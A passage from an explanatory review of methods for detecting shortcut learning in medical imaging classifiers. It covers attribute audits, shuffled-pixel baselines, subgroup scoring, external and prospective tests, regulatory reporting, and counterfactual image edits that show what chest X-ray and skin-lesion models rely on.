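where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute *A* is known. If half the patients are ill, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. A marker on 90% of the ill patients' films and 10% of the healthy patients' films then has a utility of 0.53. With 63% and 37%, the utility is only 0.05.

The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. An attribute must score high on both to become a shortcut. But if one clinic supplies most of the cancers, a network could guess the clinic by recognising cancer. When the disease affects the image, the researchers train separate networks on the ill and healthy patients, so that neither can use the diagnosis to predict the attribute.

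They audited a public training set of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, after dropping those with missing records. The label was malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

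The original image height and width were easy to detect even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. They probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. A team that checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three attributes with the highest scores.

The researchers measured how much damage a utility as small as 0.05 could do. They added an artificial attribute with a chosen utility to the images, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the attribute contradicted the label. At the utilities in the top three rows, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough upper limit, because the artificial attribute was perfectly detectable and a new hospital would seldom reverse a link completely. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, found that attributes with higher utility caused larger drops,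 and that among attributes with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more harm.

The audit works only for attributes that someone has recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a cancer clinic whose photographs often include a ruler, because doctors use one to track a tumour's growth. An audit would miss the ruler unless someone had recorded its presence. A high score doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut either, since a genuine risk factor can also be visible and informative, so a doctor has to judge which it is.

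Researchers can measure some unrecorded properties from the films themselves. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues compared the distribution of grey levels in 1,000 pneumonia films and 1,000 normal films from each of their collections. In PadChest and the RSNA set, the backgrounds formed clusters that came mostly from ill patients or mostly from healthy ones. CheXpert showed no clear difference, yet networks could still predict pneumonia from CheXpert films without the lungs, so similar grey levels do not show that a data set is free of shortcuts.

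The contrast and sharpness detectors that Zhang and colleagues used on COVIDx can also check computer-generated images. When the team compared 943 generated normal X-rays with 1,000 real ones, the contrast detector had an AUROC of 0.05, which separates the two groups as well as 0.95 would, but with the labels reversed. If developers added generated X-rays to a rare disease class, a model could learn to use contrast as a shortcut for the disease.

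Adding real films from elsewhere carries the same risk. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues had 4,878 normal films and 992 pneumonia films from CheXpert, and added 3,886 pneumonia films from the RSNA set to balance the two classes. A rule that called every RSNA film positive and every CheXpert film negative would score an AUROC of 0.90 on the combined data.

### Baselines that should fail

The next step is to train models that should not be able to do the task. One predicts the source of each film. Another predicts the disease after the relevant anatomy has been blacked out, which worked well in the lung-removal experiments on COVID-19 and pneumonia films. A third gets no image. For PadChest, *Mask of Truth* reports simple models that used only the patient's birth year, sex and projection. Their AUROC was 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.72 for fluid around the lungs and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. An image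 model that scores 0.77 for an enlarged heart therefore does no better than a simple model given three entries from the records.

Blacking out the anatomy with a mask that follows the lung edges leaves real signs of disease visible, because fluid around the lungs collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the heart lies between the lungs. *Mask of Truth* therefore also used rectangular masks, and had a radiology resident read 75 films, most of them masked, to see what a doctor could still legitimately diagnose.

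A model can also pass this test and still use a shortcut inside the anatomy. On photographs of the eye, networks trained to detect glaucoma had an AUROC of 0.58 or less without the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye, and 0.78 with only the disc, as one would hope. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one of the two classes, the disc-only network's AUROC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. The network was therefore sensitive to disc size, which alone isn't a sign of glaucoma.

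Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, turned a baseline of this kind into a forecast. They randomly shuffled the pixels of each image, which destroys every shape but keeps the number of dark and bright pixels. They then trained the same kind of network on the shuffled images. Anything it learned had to come from overall brightness and contrast, which the researchers assumed would not help at another hospital. They subtracted that part from the internal score:

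estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5.

The method needs no external data and no list of suspects. The researchers compared its estimates with real external tests, and the table gives some of the results. (Rounding explains the small discrepancies.)

| Training data | Internal | Shuffled | Estimated external | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays from Boston | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 at Stanford, 0.76 at the NIH |
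| X-rays from Stanford | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 in Boston, 0.76 at the NIH |
| X-rays from Boston and the NIH | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 at Stanford |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 in Toronto |
| Heart recordings (ECGs) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 at another site |

The most striking result is in the COVID-19 row, where a network whose input showed no ribs or lungs scored 0.80. The forecast of 0.68 was also far closer to the external AUROC than the internal score of 0.99 was. Across all eleven comparisons in the study, the forecast differed from the external AUROC by about 0.05 on average, and the internal score differed by about 0.17. Adding a second hospital to the training data did not solve the problem, since the model trained on Boston and NIH films did worse at Stanford than the one trained on Boston films alone.

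For the Stanford model, though, the internal score was the better guide, and for the ECGs the estimate was much too low. One reason may be that the formula subtracts everything a network could learn from brightness, even if the real model barely uses it. Disease can also change the brightness of a film, and then the method treats a medical sign as a bias. Still, networks trained on shuffled images scored only 0.52 on average on shuffled images from other sites, so most of what they had learned was specific to the sites they were trained on. The method misses shortcuts that depend on shape or position, such as the style of a letter or the height of the shoulders.

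### Scores by subgroup

A team can split the test set by the suspected shortcut and score a trained model on each part separately. Suppose 200 ill and 800 healthy patients have chest X-rays. The model has learned to score every AP film above every PA film but reads the lungs poorly. The hospital sets the cut-off so that the model flags all AP films and no PA films.

| Films | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Ill patients found | False alarms | AUROC |
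|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 180 | 80 | 180 | 80 | 0.60 |
| PA | 20 | 720 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 180 | 80 | 0.92 |

Overall, the model detects 90% of the ill patients and correctly classifies 90% of the healthy ones. The AUROC of 0.92 is high because, in 81% of pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, the ill one has an AP film and the healthy one a PA film. The model ranks all of those pairs correctly without using any information from the lungs. Within either projection it does only slightly better than chance, and it misses every ill patient who was well enough to stand for a PA film.

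The table needs both the AUROC and the error counts, because false alarms can multiply while the AUROC barely changes, as happened with surgical ink. The groups also need enough patients. If a model found 10 of the 20 ill patients with PA films, its true detection rate could be between about 27% and 73%.

Splitting the test set requires labels for the shortcut, and sometimes nobody has them. The chest drain problem was found only because a radiologist went back and labelled the films. A model can also do poorly on one group for reasons other than a shortcut, such as milder disease that is harder to see.

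### Does the model use the trait, or only encode it?

If a model does worse for older patients, a team can next check whether its internal features reveal age. *SHORTKIT-ML* offers more than 20 methods for checks of this kind, and its tests show why a team shouldn't rely on just one. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the methods flagged one every time. Requiring at least seven of twelve methods to agree removed the false alarms, but only five detected a weak planted signal, so that rule would have missed it.

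Even when an alarm is correct, the model may not use the trait for its diagnosis. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues tested this by changing how strongly models encode age. They gave a network two outputs, one for fluid around the lungs and one for the patient's age. During training, they multiplied the age output's influence on the shared features by a chosen number. Positive numbers made the features encode more information about age, and negative numbers made them encode less. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

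For each model, the researchers measured how accurately a simple formula could predict a patient's age from the model's features, and how much the model's error rates changed with age. If a model uses age as a shortcut, hiding age should make its error rates more even across ages, so the error in predicting age should correlate negatively with the unevenness.

| Training data | Average age gap between ill and healthy | Correlation |
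|---|---|---|
| Balanced by age | About zero | 0.12, not significant |
| Original NIH films | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Selected to widen the gap | 11.2 years | −0.67 |

The test responded as it should and detected a weak shortcut in the original data, where the age gap was small. The researchers also compared models that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in models trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data. Knowing that a model encodes age therefore helps very little in predicting whether it performs differently for old and young patients.

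The test gave a different result on skin photographs. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance varied by up to 53% per decade of age. Yet changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on this variation. The variation may instead arise because acne looks different in older people, or because the data contain too few older patients with it. However, the *p*-value was 0.07, so a small shortcut effect remains possible.

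The method needs records of the trait and the ability to train dozens of models. It shows whether a shortcut is present but not how much harm the shortcut does. A hospital that buys a finished product can't use the method.

### Testing at other hospitals

An external test checks the whole model at once, so it can catch shortcuts that nobody has thought of. It should use the cut-off that the hospital would use. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* cites a chest X-ray model that, at the same cut-off, correctly cleared between 56.6% and 100% of normal films across five data sets. An AUROC wouldn't have shown that difference, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

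An external test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals, so a team should also look for a hospital where the suspected shortcut doesn't predict the diagnosis. Harkness and colleagues tested their British COVID-19 models in Leeds and in Granada, Spain. The Granada films were all PA and came from one type of scanner, so neither projection nor scanner type could help a model there. The models did adequately in Britain and poorly in Spain. That is consistent with a shortcut, but the Spanish films had also been cropped in advance and came from a different mix of patients, either of which could have lowered performance.

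The researchers learned more from the Leeds films by running two variations of the test. In one, they removed all patients with other kinds of pneumonia, and in the other, they counted those patients as positive. A model that detects pneumonia in general, rather than COVID-19 in particular, should do better on both variations than on the original test. They concluded that the models routinely failed when patients had other lung disease and when radiologists had rated the COVID-19 as mild, problems that an overall external score would not have revealed.

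### Prospective trials

Unlike the tests above, a trial can show whether patients are better off when doctors use a system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far in breast screening. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 Swedish women to screening with AI support and 52,872 to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them detect cancers.

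The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Many are cancers that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse, as it was designed to do, but the difference was too small to show that AI support prevents interval cancers. Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, and epocrates reports that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

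A shortcut could not easily have produced a false result here, because both groups came from the same screening programme and a cancer that appears a year later doesn't depend on what the software highlighted. But the trial doesn't show which features the software used. If part of the benefit came from a clue specific to the Swedish machines, that part would be real for the women in the trial but could disappear when a clinic replaced its equipment. The sensitivity results were consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, which makes a shortcut based on either less worrying.

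Trials could reveal more if researchers examined the systems' errors. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review in which only 7% of 41 randomised trials of machine learning reported details of performance errors. Trials are also slow, so they make sense for systems that have already passed quicker tests. This trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and these results appeared in January 2026.

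### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Reporting guidelines cover several of these tests. CLAIM, a 2020 checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, has items on external testing, the cases a model got wrong, and how any heatmaps were validated. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a European Society of Radiology subcommittee, presents CLAIM as a way to reduce bias and improve research. TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for studies of prediction models, calls for results in important subgroups. CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI govern what a paper reports, so a team can comply by stating that it did no external test. *State of abdominal CT datasets* found no established quality checklist for public image collections and had to adapt one from tools made for other purposes.

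The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have published joint guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The fourth, as summarised by Ong Ly and colleagues, is that training and test sets should not overlap and that developers should consider how and where the data were acquired. These principles are advisory, whereas the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases. The high-risk category was set to include many diagnostic devices, but the requirements did not yet apply to them in December 2026.

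Published evidence on commercial products falls well short of this. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, searched for validation studies of radiology products in November 2024. According to Osaka Metropolitan University's summary, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), only 77 of 545 studies, covering 52 of 252 products, described the patients and gave results by subgroup. Among data sets used to test tuberculosis software, 67% were at risk of being too small to compare men and women. These gaps matter because several AI systems have performed differently across racial and ethnic groups, according to the systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*.

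Shortcuts can also involve attributes other than age, sex and ethnicity. The skin-lesion audit ranked the year and size of the image above all the patient traits. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the package inserts of products approved in Japan. None gave results by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital, and only three (15%) gave them by scanner manufacturer. One of these, a system for finding lung nodules, detected 65% of them on one manufacturer's machines and 69% on another's, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient. A hospital that buys one of the other products can't learn from the insert whether its scanners affect the results, and would have to test the software on its own images.

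## How can edited images show what a model relies on?

A researcher who suspects that a marker on an X-ray affects a model's output can change the marker and run the model on the edited copy, called a counterfactual image. The original and the copy show the same patient on the same machine, so if the edit changed nothing else, any difference in output must come from the marker. Comparing real X-rays from two hospitals can't isolate the marker's effect, because the patients and scanners differ too.

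A heatmap can't reliably show how a model's output would change if the image were edited. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) explains that attribution methods identify the features that support the current prediction, while a counterfactual image shows what would need to change for the prediction to change. A counterfactual image supports causal claims only about the model. If adding fluid to an X-ray raises the predicted probability of a hernia, the model links fluid to hernias, whether or not the two are related in patients.

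### A recipe for the test

The marker and shoulder edits in the COVID-19 audit covered only a few films. A fuller test has five steps:

1. State the suspected feature and the expected effect in advance.
2. Edit the feature in many images, without using heatmaps to choose them.
3. In the same images, edit a control region of equal size that shouldn't matter.
4. For each image, subtract the change in output after the control edit from the change after the real edit.
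5. Repeat in the opposite direction, with images that have the feature to begin with.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Hospital A treats many pneumonia patients and has its own style of marker. A team edits 200 films from hospital B, replacing B's marker with A's, and does the reverse on 200 films from A. As a control, it swaps the date stamps, which are as large and bright as the markers but look the same at both hospitals. The table shows the average change in the model's log odds of pneumonia.

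| Films | Marker swapped | Date stamp swapped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B, edited to match A | +1.5 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| From A, edited to match B | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.1 |

A's marker multiplies the predicted odds of pneumonia by about 4, and B's marker divides them by about 3. In the control edits, editing alone raised the output slightly. If the model were reacting only to signs of editing, the marker swaps would have moved the output in the same direction in both rows.

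Pairing each film with its edited copy makes the test much more precise. If the differences in the first row have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√200 = 0.14, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 1.7. Comparing 200 edited films with 200 films of other patients, whose log odds might have a standard deviation of 4, would give a standard error of 0.40. The team should also report how many decisions changed, which the spurious score measures, because very large changes in a few films can produce the same average as smaller changes in many.

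Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, ran a simpler test on 200 X-rays from the RSNA set, half of them with pneumonia. They used Nano Banana, a general-purpose AI image editor, to remove markers and other labels. The AUROC of a classifier built on a chest X-ray foundation model changed only from 0.965 to 0.967, and they concluded that it did not rely strongly on these marks. That conclusion holds only for these X-rays. They had trained the classifier's final layer on X-rays from Stanford, so a shortcut based on Stanford's markers might not have shown up. A shift in all the scores could also have left the AUROC nearly unchanged, as largely happened with surgical ink.

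### Adding a disease to a real X-ray

Cutting and pasting works for markers, but adding a realistic disease requires an image generator. *RoentMod* combines two existing programs without further training. The first, RoentGen, generates chest X-rays from text descriptions and was trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The second lets RoentGen start from a real film. It adds random noise to the film, then removes the noise step by step, guided by a prompt such as "left upper lobe mass". Adding more noise allows the film to change more.

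Two readers who didn't know the prompts each checked 400 edited films. They judged 745 of the 800 realistic (93%), but the researchers included no real films, so it is unknown how often the readers would have called a real one artificial. For six conditions, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of films. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70%. For most prompts, an unrequested enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of films. It appeared in 92% of films with added oedema, where it makes more medical sense.

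When the researchers added these six findings to normal films one at a time, all four published models they tested raised their predictions for other diseases too. In Google's ElixrB model, predictions of pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. The effect was smallest in Ark+, despite its strong reaction to lung masses described earlier.

Some of these increases may have been correct, because the edits had enlarged the heart in many films. The study also compared the edited films with untouched originals, not with films the generator had redrawn without adding a disease, so the models could have reacted partly to traces of the generator. The researchers acknowledge that some changes may be invisible to human readers. The results are good evidence that the models confuse diseases, but weaker evidence of how much they do.

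Edited films can also help correct a shortcut. The researchers trained a new model on 65,315 real films from the NIH archive and 136,000 synthetic ones, most of them edited to add a disease. The table shows the AUROC of an existing model trained only on real NIH films, followed by that of the new model.

| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
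| Oedema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.91 | not tested |
| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

PadChest and CheXpert give the fairest test because neither supplied X-rays for the new model or the generator. Most of the gains on these two datasets were small. Part of the improvement may come from other differences in training, since the older model was ready-made, not a copy retrained without the edited X-rays.

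Retraining removed most of the confusion between diseases but introduced a milder shortcut in the opposite direction. Each edited film was meant to show only one disease, so the new model tended to lower its prediction for one disease when another was present, even though real patients often have several.

### Changing the projection

A generator can also change a property of the whole film. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* presents RadCF, which can redraw an AP film as a PA film or vice versa. To test it, the researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs on data with ten levels of bias. At the strongest level, 81% of the PA training films showed fluid, compared with 0.6% of the AP films.

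Switching the projection changed 11% of predictions at the lowest level of bias and 47% at the highest. The effect of control edits, such as mirroring the film or slightly changing its brightness, was about the same at every level of bias. The AUROC on real films stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so a developer with only one of these classifiers would have had little reason to suspect a shortcut.

In these training runs, adding films with switched projections to the training data cut the share of changed predictions under the strongest bias from 59.3% to 11.5%, while the AUROC on real films stayed about the same (0.703 before and 0.712 after). The researchers used one generator to make the training films and another for the test. With a single generator, a classifier could have seemed robust because it had learned to ignore that generator's edits. But the two generators were variants of the same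 design, so they may share some faults.

### What else did the edit change?

An edited-image test is misleading if the edit changes more than intended. After RadCF switched the projection, a separate classifier found the original fluid status in only 73% of films. Some of the mismatches were probably that classifier's own errors, but where the edit had added or removed fluid, a changed prediction would be correct. Such edits seem to account for only a small part of the 47%, since the figure was 11% at the lowest level of bias.

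One problem with using classifiers to check the edits is that the result can depend on the classifier. When the researchers used RadCF to add or remove fluid, its measured success rate on the same images ranged from 32% to 47% across six other classifiers.

One remedy is to restore the original pixels everywhere outside the edited region. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, compute the final image as

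(1 − *A*) × original + *A* × generated,

where the mask *A* is 0 outside the region and up to 1 inside it. This reduced the average error in areas that should have stayed the same from 0.0190 to 0.0075, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In a blinded check of 240 edits, readers judged that 93.3% had made the requested change without other unwanted changes or obvious flaws. The formula can't tell whether the mask is in the right place, however, and masks are little use for changing age, sex or projection, which affect the whole film.

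Edited images may also look unlike any of the model's training images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, experts could not distinguish generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but they identified generated cross-sectional scans of the retina more often than chance. A classifier could react to the same signs that experts noticed in those scans, or to traces that no expert can see. The control edit should therefore use the same generator.

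The generator may have learned the same bias as the model under test. The unrequested enlarged hearts in *RoentMod* may be an example. Peng and colleagues warn that a prompt for an ultrasound scan of an older person's neck arteries can produce large, unrequested plaques. If a classifier then rates the artery as older, the test can't show whether the classifier used the plaque or some other sign of age.

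*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* checked a generator for pathology slides by running three independent classifiers on the edited images. All three outputs moved in the intended direction, which is reassuring but can't rule out a bias shared by all three classifiers.

A stronger check is to compare results on edited images with results on real ones. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners and edited the test X-rays to look as if they came from another's. The resulting changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93 with the changes on real X-rays from the other scanners. Sharpening the image, the best of the simple alterations, reached only 0.30.

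The correlation of 0.93 probably overstates how well the method works. There were only two scanner changes, and real performance fell in one and rose in the other, so predicting those two directions correctly would produce much of the correlation. The rank correlation was 0.49. With mammograms, the edited images predicted the right direction in 96% of cases but understated the drop. They are therefore better for warning that a new scanner may cause trouble than for predicting how much. The generator must also be trained on images from the new scanner, though these don't need diagnoses.

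### Finding features nobody suspected

These tests all require someone to name a feature first. In their audit of skin-lesion classifiers, DeGrave and colleagues instead used generators to find changes that affected the output, and dermatologists described what had changed. They audited five classifiers, including two from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained separate generators to produce realistic images that moved its output to a chosen value. The generators were also trained to approximately recover the original image from the edited one.

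The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. The dermatologists compared the two versions with each other, so any change that the generator made to both would not show up as a difference. They didn't know which version was which. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers turned these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs.

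The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion. Dermatologists noted it in most pairs, and they use it themselves to recognise melanoma. But the pairs also differed in the hair, texture and colour of the surrounding skin. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the senior researcher Roxana Daneshjou suggests that hair could become a shortcut if many of the melanomas in a training set happened to be on hairy skin.

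In the generated image pairs, a pinker image moved one classifier's output toward benign and another's toward malignant. The researchers confirmed this by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs with a formula, which moved the outputs in the same directions. A heatmap would probably have missed this shortcut because the colour change affects the whole image.

Darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict cancer, but the generators had not separated skin tone from lighting, so the researchers couldn't tell which was responsible. The method is also limited to differences that dermatologists can see and describe. According to the review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, Lang and colleagues (2024) automated part of the search with a generator that picks out the most important visual attributes, but experts still have to work out what those attributes mean.

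The method also takes a lot of computing and expert time. DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and photograph type, and each took between a week and a month on a single graphics processor. The final comparison used 192 photographs and five classifiers, or 960 pairs. At about 30 minutes for every 20 pairs, that is 24 hours of work for each of the two dermatologists, plus the time they spent screening out flawed images. Training the generators also required access to each classifier's internal weights, which the developers of several other systems refused to share. A hospital that has bought such a system can still swap markers and compare the scores, as long as the software shows them.
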